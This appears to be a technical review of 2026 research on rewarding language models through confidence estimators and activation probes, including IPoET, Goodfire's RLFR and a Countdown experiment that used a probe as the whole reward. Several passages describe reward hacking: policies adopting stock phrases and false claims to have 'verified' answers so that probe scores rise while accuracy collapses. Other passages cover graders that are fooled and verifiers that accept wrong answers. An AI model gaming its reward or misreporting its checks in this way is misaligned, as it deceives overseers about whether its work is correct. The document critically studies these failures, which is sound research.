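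Other groups have found stated confidence to be much more accurate in mathematics than it was in the results above. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, trained a small four-layer network on the policy's final-layer activations, using rollouts from ordinary outcome training. Its score never enters the reward. On five mathematics benchmarks with Qwen3-8B, the network had an AUROC of 0.896 and an ECE of 0.096, compared with 0.857 and 0.105 for RLCR. Its AUROC lead over RLCR was 0.04, while the estimator without feedback led RLCR by 0.24 in the earlier mathematics results. The benchmarks differ, so the two leads aren't directly comparable, but the larger one is probably not typical. The small network also left the policy unchanged, whereas RLCR's accuracy ended 9.9 points lower, a gap that Damani and colleagues did not see.

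The estimator's advantage may come partly from not having to write its confidence down. A policy that states only a few round numbers gives many answers the same confidence, which lowers its AUROC. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, took an outcome-trained Qwen3-8B and replaced its written confidence with the probability-weighted average of the digits it could have written. On mathematics, this raised AUROC from 0.775 to 0.864 without further training. The same change raised RLCR's AUROC only from 0.831 to 0.852. So a policy's digit probabilities can contain finer confidence information than the number it writes, and a developer can recover some of it without building a second model.

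Fan and colleagues also trained a policy to express its confidence as the relative probability of two reserved tokens, backpropagating the squared error directly through that probability. In one run, the policy reached an AUROC of 0.933 on mathematics. It gave users 372 confidence thresholds, compared with 15 for RLCR.

### What training against the estimator adds

Xu and colleagues separated the effect of step 3 from that of step 4 with Qwen on HotpotQA. After the policy had trained against the frozen estimator, the same estimator was better at judging the policy's answers. AUROC and the Brier score improved, ECE fell from 0.087 to 0.055, and accuracy rose by 1.1 points. This is good evidence that the policy's responses changed in a way that helped the estimator, since the estimator had not changed and had never trained on the new policy's text.

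Refitting the estimator then improved the confidence estimates further, mostly on unfamiliar benchmarks. But ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.055 to 0.107, so the refit seems to have worsened the final system's calibration there. One possible reason is that the policy had by then trained for longer on the training questions. If the fresh responses came from those questions, the policy would have been right more often than it is on new ones, and the estimator would have learned to be overconfident. The group doesn't test this explanation.

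Extra training could also have contributed to the final gain. IPoET's policy is the outcome-trained policy in the comparison plus another phase of training, which may make answers easier to judge whatever the reward. The group did train RLCR for as many steps as IPoET, and RLCR's AUROC on HotpotQA hardly changed. A better control, which the group doesn't report, would be to continue training with the plain outcome reward for the same number of steps and then fit an estimator.

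The final estimator had also learned from two stages of the policy's training instead of one. Ni and colleagues found that, even when the policy got no feedback, their network did better learning from rollouts collected throughout training than from the same number of responses by the finished policy. This can't explain the improvement with the frozen estimator, but it may explain some of the further improvement from the refit.

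Training both models at the same time worked worse than training them in turns. On HotpotQA, joint training gave an accuracy of 60.5%, an AUROC of 0.773 and a Brier score of 0.209. The accuracy is below that of the starting policy, and the Brier score is worse than the 0.195 that an estimator gets with no feedback. Xu and colleagues suggest that the policy kept changing before the estimator could adjust, so the policy was learning from an outdated estimator. A more specific guess, based on the formula $s(2p - s)$, is that an outdated estimator more often gives scores far above the true chance, and honest attempts at those questions then earn negative rewards.

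More rounds didn't help much either. With mathematics training, a further round left AUROC unchanged on the training task, raised it marginally on unfamiliar benchmarks, and made the Brier score slightly worse on both. Splitting the same amount of training into four short phases instead of two long ones made little difference (AUROC 0.873 against 0.878).

The extra rounds may still be worth running to guard against reward hacking, since a policy can exploit a fixed grader more easily than one that keeps learning. *Cooper* (2025) reports that updating a reward model during reinforcement learning counters the reward hacking that occurs with a static one. IPoET's main configuration lacks this protection because the refit happens after the policy has finished training.

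### More informative reasoning or convenient wording

The policy can earn IPoET's reward by reasoning more informatively or by using wording that happens to move the estimator's score in the right direction. Either helps someone who uses this policy with this estimator, but it is less clear whether any other reader would benefit.

When a HotpotQA question lacks a paragraph needed for the answer, a policy might learn to state what is missing, for example that none of the paragraphs gives a director's birthplace. Any careful reader would then trust the answer less. The policy might instead learn to write longer responses when it is unsure, or to use a stock phrase that this estimator happens to associate with errors. These habits would earn the same reward, but they would reveal the policy's doubt only to a reader that had learned what they mean. They could also stop working on questions where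 length or phrasing depends on something else.

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), a predictor that used only two surface cues, how many steps an agent had taken and how much it had written, reached an AUROC between 0.787 and 0.855 in three simulated environments. In two of them, it did at least as well as the confidence the agent had been trained to state.

Xu and colleagues interpret their result as more informative reasoning. However, neither the paper nor its appendices compare the wording of responses before and after step 3, or score them with an independent estimator. Every score in the ablation comes from the estimator in the reward or from its refitted version. After HotpotQA training, IPoET's gain in AUROC over the estimator without feedback fell on unfamiliar benchmarks, from 0.043 to 0.014 with Qwen and from 0.009 to −0.009 with Llama. This is weak evidence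 of cues tied to the training task, because gains from any kind of training tend to shrink on unfamiliar questions.

Damani and colleagues ran roughly the right test on RLCR. They trained new classifiers on the text of an outcome-trained policy, and others on the text of an RLCR policy with its confidence numbers removed. Classifiers with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters did better on the RLCR text, which includes a written analysis of what might be wrong. Those with 7 billion did about equally well on both, apparently because a larger classifier can extract the information in the analysis from the solution alone. The IPoET results fit this, since an 8-billion-parameter estimator did no better on RLCR's responses (AUROC 0.753) than on those of the outcome-trained policy (0.757).

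Applying the same test to IPoET would mean training new estimators, preferably from another model family and in several sizes, on responses from before and after step 3. If only the original estimator improved, the policy would have learned that estimator's quirks. If small estimators improved and large ones didn't, the reasoning would have become more explicit without containing much new information.

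*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why an outside reader is useful. It trained policies on medical and science questions with one language model as the grader, while a separate panel of models scored the same answers. When GPT-4o-mini was the grader, its scores rose sharply, but the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. A stronger grader reduced the gap but didn't close it. IPoET's use of true outcomes should make this kind of failure less severe, because the policy can't raise its reward just by raising the estimator's confidence, though it can still learn to write for that particular estimator.

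## Rewarding corrections with probes on a frozen copy

IPoET's reward still includes the true outcome. In February 2026, Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire released Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR), a method that doesn't use the true outcome. It trains a model to correct its own false claims, using only probes to assess whether a correction is right. After training, Gemma-3-12B-IT makes 10% fewer false claims in long answers, and 58% fewer when probes also monitor the model as it writes and prompt it to correct itself.

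### One false claim through the pipeline

In an answer about Babe Ruth, the model wrote that he was a 12-time World Series champion. RLFR handles a claim like this as follows:

1. A localization probe reads the activations token by token and marks the stretches of text that make a checkable claim.
2. A classification probe reads the activations across that stretch and estimates the chance that the claim is false. It flags the claim if the estimate is at least 70%.
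3. In a separate context, the policy sees the question, the answer so far and the flagged claim. It chooses to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a short continuation to match.
4. In training, the policy makes 32 attempts at this. A reward probe scores each attempt by reading it through a frozen copy of the original Gemma. There is one reward probe for corrections and another for retractions.

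In Ruth's case, the policy chose to correct the claim and wrote, correctly, that he had won seven titles. When the system is in use, it can insert this correction right after the false claim, and the policy then continues writing with the correction in its context.

The probes are more complex than the linear ones described so far. The localization probe is a small four-layer transformer, and the other three use attention to weight their input tokens.

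All four learned from labels produced by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model. Gemma wrote about 77,000 long answers to factual questions, and Gemini extracted almost five million claims from them. Gemini checked each claim twice with web search and found 65% supported and 23% false or fabricated. For the rest, either Gemini could not reach a verdict or its two checks disagreed.

Gemma then responded to the 1.14 million false claims, defending 39%, trying to correct 48% and retracting 13%. Gemini judged that only 15% of the corrections fixed the error without adding a new one, while 69% of the retractions withdrew the right claim. The reward probes were trained on Gemini's grades.

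### The reward

A probe trained to recognise a good correction isn't trained to penalise gibberish or vagueness, so the original Gemma also judges the text. The paper describes the reward as a product of legibility, substance and the probe's score. In practice, the judge's verdicts serve mostly as pass/fail checks. An illegible or badly formatted attempt gets −0.2. An attempt gets 0 if it is too vague, mentions "the student" whose work it is supposedly checking, or does something other than the action it declared.

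For attempts that pass, let $s_c$ be the correction probe's estimate that the error is fixed and $s_r$ the retraction probe's estimate that the retraction is sound. The rewards are

$$R_{\text{correct}} = \text{clip}(s_c,\ 0.1,\ 0.95)$$

$$R_{\text{retract}} = 0.65 \times \text{clip}(s_r - \lambda,\ 0.1,\ 0.95)$$

where "clip" keeps the number within the stated limits. A correction that fails a stricter test of specificity gets at most 0.65.

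The rules include the factor of 0.65 and the penalty $\lambda$ because retracting a claim is much easier than correcting it. After each batch, $\lambda$ rises if retractions make up more than 40% of the valid attempts and falls if they make up less. The rules give no positive reward for maintaining a claim, even when the claim is true and the classification probe flagged it by mistake.

This balancing changed how the policy resolved claims during training. After 60 updates, it resolved 53% of the false claims that the probes flagged, almost all by retracting them. After 360 updates, it resolved 52%, but about a third of those were now real corrections, so most of the training went into replacing retractions with corrections.

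Two simpler approaches did badly in earlier versions of the project. Fine-tuning Gemma on the graded corrections raised the share of errors it fixed by only 2 to 4 percentage points. Rewarding the policy with Gemma's written grades made the policy produce more false claims, apparently because Gemma grades corrections poorly when it has to write its grades.

### The cost comparison

Using Gemini as the grader for the first 300 updates would have cost about $344,000 in web searches alone, at 32,768 attempts per update and $35 per thousand searches. The probes and judges took 12.4 hours on 128 GPUs and cost about $3,800, which gives the ninetyfold saving.

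This leaves out the cost of the labels. At the same price per search, grading the roughly 660,000 corrections and retractions used to train the reward probes would cost about $23,000. With that cost included, the saving for a single training run is closer to thirteenfold, and it grows with each additional run that reuses the probes.

### Where the 58% comes from

Prasad and colleagues tested the model on 999 new questions, with Gemini again finding and checking the claims. The table is calculated from their published results, averaged over three seeds. "Net repairs" is the number of false claims the policy successfully corrected or retracted, minus the number of true claims it changed because a probe wrongly flagged them.

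| Set-up | False claims per answer | Net repairs | Left over | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model alone | 17.5 | | 17.5 | |
| Untrained model, corrections in context | 13.0 | 1.0 | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained model alone | 15.8 | | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model, corrections in context | 9.7 | 2.1 | 7.6 | 57% |
| Trained model, best of 32 attempts in context | 9.6 | 2.2 | 7.4 | 58% |

About 10 points of the 58 come from the policy making fewer false claims by itself (17.5 to 15.8). Another 35 come from the policy making fewer false claims after corrections appear in its context (15.8 to 9.6). The remaining 13 come from the repairs themselves (9.6 to 7.4).

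The untrained model gets a 31% reduction from the same probes, so more than half of the headline figure requires no reinforcement learning. Most of that 31% comes from context. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge in Goodfire's announcement that interrupting the answer with corrections helps, even when the corrections are not very good. Training adds about 26 percentage points when the probes are running and 10 when they are not.

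It is unclear why corrections in context help so much. An early correction stops the model from building on the error, and it may also make the model more careful in general. False claims that the probes never flagged also fell, from 6.2 to 4.2 per answer, which is some evidence that the model became more careful.

The 10-point gain is the smallest but perhaps the most interesting, because the reward never scores the original answer, only attempts to deal with claims that a probe has already flagged. Learning to correct errors seems to have made the model slightly less likely to make them. At 60 updates, when the policy mostly just retracted claims, its answers still contained as many false claims as before training.

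The repaired answers are also less tidy than one would expect from the figure. When the policy retracts a false claim, the claim stays in the answer and is followed by a sentence retracting it. An average answer contains about six such interruptions, one of them about a true claim. Of the false claims that the probes caught, the policy fixed 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%.

### Side effects

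The model made fewer false claims mainly because its claims were more accurate, not because it made fewer of them. Without corrections in context, it made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. With corrections in context, it made 59.1, but this drop explains only a little of the improvement, since the share of claims that were false also fell, from 28% for the untrained model to 16%.

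Scores on ten standard benchmarks mostly stayed within a point of the untrained model's. The largest change was a drop from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The mathematics results are weak evidence about whether training reduced the model's ability, because the untrained Gemma scored only 23.3 on MATH in this set-up, while Google reports 83.8. Tests that capture so little of a model's ability could easily fail to detect a loss. When Gemini compared answers from the two models side by side, it picked the trained model's 50.9% of the time.

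The group also used KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, to measure how far training had moved the model's next-token probabilities. On text written by the original model, the divergence averaged 0.013 per token within true claims and 0.017 within false ones. Prasad and colleagues take the difference as a sign that training mainly changed how the model handles false claims. But the effect may be less specific, because false claims probably tend to come where the model is unsure of the next word, and small changes in the weights would move its probabilities more there anyway.

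In about 3% of answers, corrections in context derailed the model. In one answer about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the policy first corrected a detail, then wrote that it knew of no such case, and spent the rest of the answer discussing the case and retracting what it had just written.

### Did the representations stay the same?

In Goodfire's announcement, Prasad and colleagues conclude from these results that changing behaviour was "far easier than changing representations".

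Their main evidence is a transfer test. The trained policy wrote 32 attempts for each flagged claim. A majority vote chose between correcting and retracting, and the reward probe then picked the highest-scoring attempt of that kind. The group ran the test with the probes reading the original model's activations, then with the probes reading the policy's own. The policy resolved about 55% of the flagged false claims either way. The paper's text describes this as a single-seed result, but its full results list three seeds, and the two rates are within a percentage point of each other for each seed.

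This test would probably miss a good deal of damage to the probes. A single attempt by the trained policy resolves 52% of the claims, and selecting among 32 attempts using votes and probe scores adds only three points, so even a badly degraded probe might not have lowered the total by much. The same selection helps the untrained model much more, raising its share from 17% to 31%, compared with 22% when Gemma's written grades replace the probe's scores. Training has presumably made the 32 attempts more alike, which leaves the probe less to choose between.

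Picking the best attempt also depends only on the order of the scores, so the test would miss the kind of drift that Bottman and Oblomkov found, where a probe's scores shifted but mostly kept their order.

The classification probe, which the announcement covers in less detail, provides somewhat better evidence. On the trained policy's activations, with its cutoff still at 0.7, it caught 61% of the false claims, compared with 62% on the untrained model, and raised 1.3 false alarms per answer instead of 1.2. A large drift in its scores would have changed these figures more. But this probe was used only to select claims to work on, not to score the policy's attempts, so the policy learned to satisfy a different probe.

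Developers could test the reward probes more directly by running the same graded corrections and retractions through the original and trained models and measuring the old probes' AUROC and calibration error on each. A larger calibration error on the trained model would reveal drift that the best-of-32 test can't detect. If the AUROC fell, a retrained probe would show whether the information could still be extracted.

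Even a clean result would not support the word "easier", because with frozen reading the policy gets no reward for changing its activations, so the two routes never competed. A small learning rate and a penalty for drifting also kept the policy close to the original model. RLFR's stable probes are consistent with what Fel and colleagues found with frozen reading, but neither result shows that a probe would stay accurate if training rewarded changes to the activations it reads. Elsewhere, Prasad and colleagues are more careful, calling the result a first data point and accepting that longer training might change it.

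### Text exploits and the shared grader

Even when the probes read a frozen copy, the policy can still learn to write text that fools them. Gemini's verdicts offer some protection against mistaking this for real improvement, because wording that fools only the probes would raise the reward without raising the share of claims that Gemini counts as resolved. That share tripled on single attempts, from 17% to 52%, so the policy clearly learned more than wording that fools only the probes.

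The reward probes learned from Gemini's judgments. If Gemini overrates some kind of correction, the probes will learn to overrate it too, the policy will learn to write it, and Gemini will then count it as a success.

In one of the 20 randomly chosen interventions that the paper prints, Gemini appears to have accepted a partly wrong correction. The policy had invented a perfumer at the Brazilian company Natura. It corrected itself by denying that he existed and adding that Natura relies on in-house teams and outside perfume houses instead of a single perfumer. Gemini graded this as a full fix, although its notes mention that Natura does have a prominent in-house perfumer.

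All 12 corrections among the 20 open with "actually, let me check that", reject the specific claim, and usually replace it with something more general. The prompt suggests the opening phrase, though the model has no means of checking anything. Replacing an invented detail with a safe generality helps the reader. But a policy would also pick up this sort of habit if the probe scored generalities highly, and these grades can't separate the two explanations.

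The group checked more than 500 labels and grades by hand, repeating the web searches, but did not report an error rate. People, or a model from another company, could grade a few hundred corrections from before and after training to show how much of the improvement depends on Gemini's judgement.

### What this shows about calibration

RLFR does not train the model to state probabilities, and the paper reports no calibration error for anything the policy writes. Prasad and colleagues report that the probes' estimates are well calibrated on held-out data, but users see only an unqualified claim, sometimes followed by a correction or an admission of doubt.

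The trained model admits doubt more often. On single attempts, it properly retracted 36% of the false claims that the probes caught, up from 13% before training. The model made these retractions only after a probe had flagged the claim, so they show little about whether it would notice its own uncertainty unprompted.

$\lambda$ keeps changing until about 40% of attempts are retractions, which is the target the developers set. That target largely decides how sure the policy has to be before it offers a correction, so the number of retractions doesn't measure how uncertain the model is either. Suppose the retraction probe gives 0.9 to a retraction. With $\lambda = 0$, the retraction earns 0.585, so a correction is the better choice only if the correction probe would score it higher than that. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the retraction earns 0.39, and a correction with an even chance of being right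 becomes the better choice.

The reward still favors retracting the claims that the policy is least able to correct. One could test whether the policy does this by making it try to correct the claims it retracted, and checking whether those corrections fail more often than the ones it made without being forced to.

In one respect the model's expressed confidence became less informative. Before training, the model stood by 29% to 43% of the true claims that the classification probe wrongly flagged, depending on the seed. Afterwards it stood by almost none, because it was never rewarded for maintaining a claim. The loss may be small in practice, because the untrained model had also defended 39% of its false claims when Gemini's labels were being collected, so its willingness to defend a claim was weak evidence that the claim was true. But the trained model defers to the probe nearly every time,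 and about one in every seven or eight of the probe's flags is wrong.

The corrections can also be overconfident. In one of the 20 examples, the model rejects an invented memoir by the comedian Marc Maron but adds the false claim that he has never published a book, when he has published several. The error is worded as confidently as the accurate corrections, so a user can't tell which are right.

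### Rewarding a linear reading of what the model knows

A smaller experiment from 2026 comes closer to rewarding a model for recognising the limits of its knowledge. kalomaze's blog post *Reinforcement Learning for Knowledge Awareness* describes training Qwen3-8B to stop treating nonexistent researchers as real when users ask detailed questions about them.

The reward comes from a linear reading of one token's activations at one layer of the frozen model. It learned from pairs of responses. For an invented researcher, the preferred response admits to not recognising the name and the other makes up an answer. For a famous real researcher, the preference is reversed, so the confident answer wins. If the two responses score $s_A$ and $s_B$, the modelled probability that A is the preferred one is

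$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B)$$

To produce the admissions of ignorance, kalomaze started the model's response with a hidden note telling it to treat the name as unfamiliar, then removed the note before fitting. Because the preference flips between real and invented people, the reading has to combine the tone of the response with some sign of whether the name is familiar, rather than just favour cautious wording. The reading identified the preferred response in every pair of the contrastive dataset.

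In the first attempt at reinforcement learning, the model began to deny knowledge of real people as well as invented ones. The training questions were unbalanced between the two groups, and the reward rose with the score without limit. In the next version, kalomaze balanced the questions and rewarded the policy for matching the distribution of scores that preferred responses get, so it gained nothing by pushing its scores far beyond those of a good response. The charts show that, over about 300 updates, the model accepted fewer invented people as real on unseen questions while still answering questions about real people.

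The two changes were made together, so it is unclear which mattered more. Capping the score seems worth trying in other probe rewards, since a score well above anything in the probe's training data is more likely to come from an exploit than from an unusually good answer.

The evidence is thin, consisting mostly of charts and one example in which the trained model rejects a false statement on another subject but garbles an unrelated detail. The post reports neither an independent probe nor a retrained one, so it doesn't show whether training changed the model's internal familiarity signal or only how the model uses it. The task is also easier than it sounds because the real researchers all have popular Wikipedia pages, so the policy could do well by learning to express doubt about any name that isn't famous. Questions about real but obscure researchers would test this, and they are also where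 users most need the model to distinguish real researchers from made-up ones.

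## Using a correctness probe as the whole reward

RLFR combined its probes with checks by the original model and a rule that balanced corrections against retractions. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, instead used a probe's score as the entire reward. The score rose to 0.99, and the policy's accuracy collapsed. This is the clearest reported failure of a probe reward, but it comes from a student project for a Stanford course, with a model of half a billion parameters, one arithmetic task and one run from each of two starting points. The study is good evidence of how such a reward can fail, but it is too small to give a reliable estimate of how often this happens.

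### A probe that picks answers well

In the Countdown task, the model gets three or four small numbers and a target, and has to write an equation that uses each number exactly once and reaches the target. For 97, 11 and 46 with a target of 62, a right answer is 97 − 46 + 11. A program gives 1 for a right equation, 0.1 for a wrong one that it can parse, and 0 if it finds no usable answer.

Yeung and Ramaswamy trained a Qwen2.5-0.5B model, already fine-tuned on Countdown solutions, on this outcome reward for 100 updates. They used RLOO, an algorithm that compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the other rollouts on the same problem. Accuracy on 50 test problems rose from 28.6% to 53.5%.

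Their probe is a logistic regression on the layer-16 activations at the token that closes the reasoning, just before the answer. On 406 problems held out from outcome training, it had an AUROC of about 0.98, compared with about 0.91 for the same kind of probe on the model before outcome training. At random points in the reasoning, the AUROC was only 0.56. The higher AUROC at the end of the reasoning makes sense for Countdown, where a model can work out what an equation equals before it answers.

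The probe was also good at comparing answers to the same problem, which RLOO depends on. Its average AUROC on this task was 0.93, against 0.65 for Xi and colleagues' probe, so poor comparisons can't explain what happened next.

The probe worked well for selecting answers. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. When the system answered only if the probe's score was at least 86%, which was about half the time, 98% of its answers were right.

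Yeung and Ramaswamy also looked for cases where the model had abandoned an earlier answer but its activations still indicated that the answer was correct. In 490 rollouts, the model wrote a correct equation and then replaced it with a wrong one. A probe fitted to the start of each answer averaged 0.86 on the first equation and 0.15 on the last, so the internal confidence changed with the answer the model was giving.

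### Two runs with the score as the reward

They then trained with the probe's score as the only reward. The program still checked every answer, but only to log the results. Run A started from the outcome-trained model, whose activations they had used to train the probe. Run B started from the earlier, fine-tuned model.

| Update | Run A, probe's score | Run A, accuracy | Run B, probe's score | Run B, accuracy |
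|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 30 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

Run A seemed to go well for about 20 updates, as the score rose by 11 points and accuracy rose slightly. Then the score rose sharply and accuracy fell. Run B had no such early period of improvement. Yeung and Ramaswamy attribute this to the probe having been trained on a different model's activations. That is plausible, but with only one run of each kind, the timing could partly be luck.

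The probe also stopped being useful as a confidence estimate. ECE is always at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so by the end the probe's ECE was at least 0.67 in run A and 0.82 in run B. At the start of run A, the probe's average confidence was 12 points below accuracy.

The size of the accuracy loss depends on the measure. The project's headline figures, 25 points for run A and 22 for run B, come from different measures.

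| Comparison | What counts as accuracy | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, start to end | Training log | 57.2% | 32.1% | −25 points |
| Run A, starting model to final model | First answer, tested afterwards | 55.0% | 23.6% | −31 points |
| Run B, start to end | Training log | 29.8% | 16.6% | −13 points |
| Run B, starting model to final model | First answer, tested afterwards | 29.0% | 7.3% | −22 points |

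A developer without an answer checker would have seen only the rising score. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses this situation for a verifier that accepts or rejects answers. Suppose it accepts 60% of rollouts and a tenth of those are wrong, so 54% of all rollouts are right. If it later accepts 90% but half of those are wrong, the reward has risen by 50% while accuracy has fallen to 45%.

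They prove that the training record alone is not enough to tell this apart from a run in which every accepted answer is right, because the prompts, responses and verdicts would look the same. Independently checking some of the accepted answers can reveal the difference. In their experiment with a language model, a correction based on such checks reversed the fall in accuracy.

### The phrases that raised the score

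At the end of run B, the policy's writing looked careful, but its arithmetic was wrong. Given 62, 58, 89 and 68 with a target of 25, it answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84. On the earlier problem with a target of 62, it used 97 twice.

Yeung and Ramaswamy counted how many of seven kinds of stock wording appeared in each rollout. The kinds included "let me", "step by step", "therefore", numbered steps, and claims to have checked the answer, such as "verified" or "this works". At least three kinds appeared in 15% of the outcome-trained model's rollouts and in 100% of rollouts from the policy at the end of run B. The correlation between the number of kinds and correctness was 0.32 in the outcome-trained model's rollouts and 0.03 in run B's final rollouts.

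This looks like a text exploit. The wording apparently raised the probe's score somewhat, and the policy learned to use it every time.

The counts are less conclusive than they seem, though. Run B did not start from the outcome-trained model, and Yeung and Ramaswamy give no count for its actual starting model, so some of the difference may predate the probe reward. They report that the exploited rollouts all open with "Let me analyze this step by step", and in their example a numbered list follows. That opening alone contains three of the seven kinds. The correlation would also have shrunk mechanically, because little variation remains once every rollout uses the phrases and only 7.7% are right.

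A more direct test would be to add the opening to fixed rollouts, or delete it, and measure how much the probe's score changes. As a related remedy, Yeung and Ramaswamy suggest fitting the probe to right and wrong solutions rewritten in the same neutral prose, but they did not try this.

In run A, the final policy tended to write many answers in a row, which Yeung and Ramaswamy call the opposite exploit. But they mention in an appendix that their training sampler stopped at the end of the first answer. If the probe runs used that sampler, the extra answers appeared only in testing and could not have earned any reward, so it is unclear what raised run A's score.

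The policy couldn't state its confidence as a number. When Yeung and Ramaswamy asked for one, it treated the question as a new Countdown problem. The closest it came to stating its confidence was claiming to have checked the answer. That claim is one of the seven kinds of wording, but Yeung and Ramaswamy don't count it separately.

### Why a high AUROC gave no protection

A correlation of 0.32 is far too weak to produce an AUROC of 0.98 by itself, so the probe must have learned mostly from something more predictive than phrases. That didn't help, because the policy could still increase its reward by raising only the part of the score that was easy to raise.

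For example, a hypothetical probe could give a right answer +2 and a wrong answer −2, add 1.5 for each stock phrase, and then squeeze the total into the range from 0 to 1. In a test set of ordinary rollouts, which contain at most one stock phrase each, right answers total at least 2 and wrong ones at most −0.5, so the AUROC is 1. Yet a wrong answer with four stock phrases totals 4 and gets a score of 98%, while a right answer with none gets 88%. The test set would not reveal this problem because it contains no answers with that many stock phrases.

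Choosing among 16 answers is safe for the same reason. The model that writes them hasn't been rewarded for using the phrases, so wrong answers full of them are rare until training makes them common.

A flawed score can do less harm as a reward than as a selector. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) tested the same faulty checkers in both roles, using a 1-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. When the checker's verdict was flipped at random 10% of the time, selecting the best of 32 answers kept 57% of the gain possible with a perfect checker, while two training runs kept 91% and 106%. When the checker tested only the answer's format, training kept 16% to 30% of the gain, and the model learned to produce the right format 97% of the time.

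Random errors mostly average out over many rollouts, and the policy can't learn to cause them. The probe's errors, by contrast, depended on the text. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of faulty verifiers and conclude that whether the policy can reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs. They describe a controlled experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the policy reached 85.6% accuracy with a correct checker but only 0.6% with one that wrongly rewarded "python". In another study, a language-model judge tended to accept answers that opened like a chain of reasoning, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

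*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports that a verifier's overall error rate is a poor guide to whether it will cause a collapse. By the same logic, a probe's AUROC may be a poor guide to whether it is fit to be a reward. Testing the probe on wrong answers written to sound careful would be more informative.

The probe's simple design may have made things worse. In early experiments, Wong and colleagues tried logistic regression probes on the last token. They found that the probes' scores depended heavily on response length, so the policy easily evaded them as its responses got longer. They switched to a probe that uses attention to combine evidence from the whole response.

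### What the probe was reading

The probe read a frozen copy of the model, which Yeung and Ramaswamy reloaded from the latest checkpoint each round. This is frozen reading within a round, but over the whole run it is closer to live reading with a delay, because the copy keeps receiving the policy's new weights. Yeung and Ramaswamy describe the policy as having "gradient access" to the probe, but no gradient passed through the probe. The updates therefore contained only the text term, and the collapse happened without direct pressure on the activations.

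Because the copy changed, the final score of 0.99 could come from new wording, new activations behind the same wording, or both. Running the final rollouts through the original copy would separate these. If the score stayed at 0.99, new wording alone could explain it, and if it dropped, the activations must have changed too. Yeung and Ramaswamy don't report this comparison, and they didn't test the final policies with a held-out or retrained probe.

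The probe's position may have mattered more than the choice of copy. Activations at the end of the reasoning depend only on the text before that point, so two rollouts with the same reasoning get the same score whatever answers follow. In ordinary outcome training, the checker grades the equation itself, but this reward didn't require the equation to be right or even to agree with the reasoning. RLFR's reward probes, by contrast, use activations from the attempted correction.

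### The steering test

Yeung and Ramaswamy also claim that training against the probe changed the effect of the probe's direction inside the model. On 97 rollouts, they paused the model at the end of its reasoning, added a multiple of that direction to the layer-16 activations, and let the model continue to its answer. As a control, they added a random direction of the same size.

Steering the outcome-trained model along the probe's direction had no clear effect. Accuracy differed from the control by −7, +2 and −3 points at the three strengths tested. *ChainSearch* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in a tiny model trained on a version of Countdown with explicit backtracking. Linear probes predicted the final outcome with an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end of the reasoning, but steering along such directions didn't reliably help. Even vectors optimised to make correct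 answers more likely fixed only 5 of 256 answers in one test and made 3 correct ones wrong.

The results seemed to change after run A. The table shows accuracy at the middle strength. The last row gives results for a second direction, from a probe fitted to phrases such as "got it". This direction also predicts correctness, but the reward did not use it.

| Model and direction | No steering | Steered | Random control |
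|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-trained, reward probe | 57.7% | 59.8% | 57.7% |
| After run A, reward probe | 23.7% | 25.3% | 17.0% |
| After run A, second probe | 27.8% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

The reward probe's direction now beat the control by 8.3 points, while the second direction made no difference. Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that training turned a direction that only predicted correctness into one that partly controls it.

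This is weak evidence. A gap of 8.3 points is about eight problems, or 1.4 standard errors if we treat the samples as independent. The claim is that the gap grew from 2.1 to 8.3 points, and that increase is only about 0.7 standard errors. At the highest strength, the gap after run A was −5.2 points.

Most of the 8.3 points also came from the control. Steering along the probe's direction raised accuracy by only 1.6 points, while steering along the random direction lowered it by 6.7. The random control scored 25.8% instead of 17.0% in the test of the second direction, which used the same model and steering strength, and the effect would have disappeared against that higher score.

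Both arms used the same rollouts, so a paired analysis might be more precise. It would require the number of answers that steering corrected and the number it made wrong. Nwadike and colleagues report these counts for their tests, but Yeung and Ramaswamy do not. Several random directions and a few hundred more problems would also help.

Accuracy may also be the wrong thing to measure. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) gives examples in which adding a "solved" direction makes a model proceed as if it had found a solution. A direction like that could control the model's confidence without making its answers better. In another setting, though, steering did affect correctness: Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, shifted Qwen2-7B's error rate by 9.1 points by steering along a correctness direction.

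### Variants that did not collapse

Yeung and Ramaswamy also trained two policies with rewards that still included the answer checker. Both started from the fine-tuned model, as run B did, and trained for 100 updates. The table shows results on 500 problems, 94 of which were also used for outcome training.

| Reward | First answer right | Answers per rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Checker only | 58.3% | 1.83 |
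| Checker times probe | 61.1% | 2.32 |
| Checker only, probe selects 4 of 8 rollouts | 59.8% | 0.91 |

Neither gain in accuracy is statistically significant when the analysis uses one rollout per problem. What matters is that neither policy collapsed.

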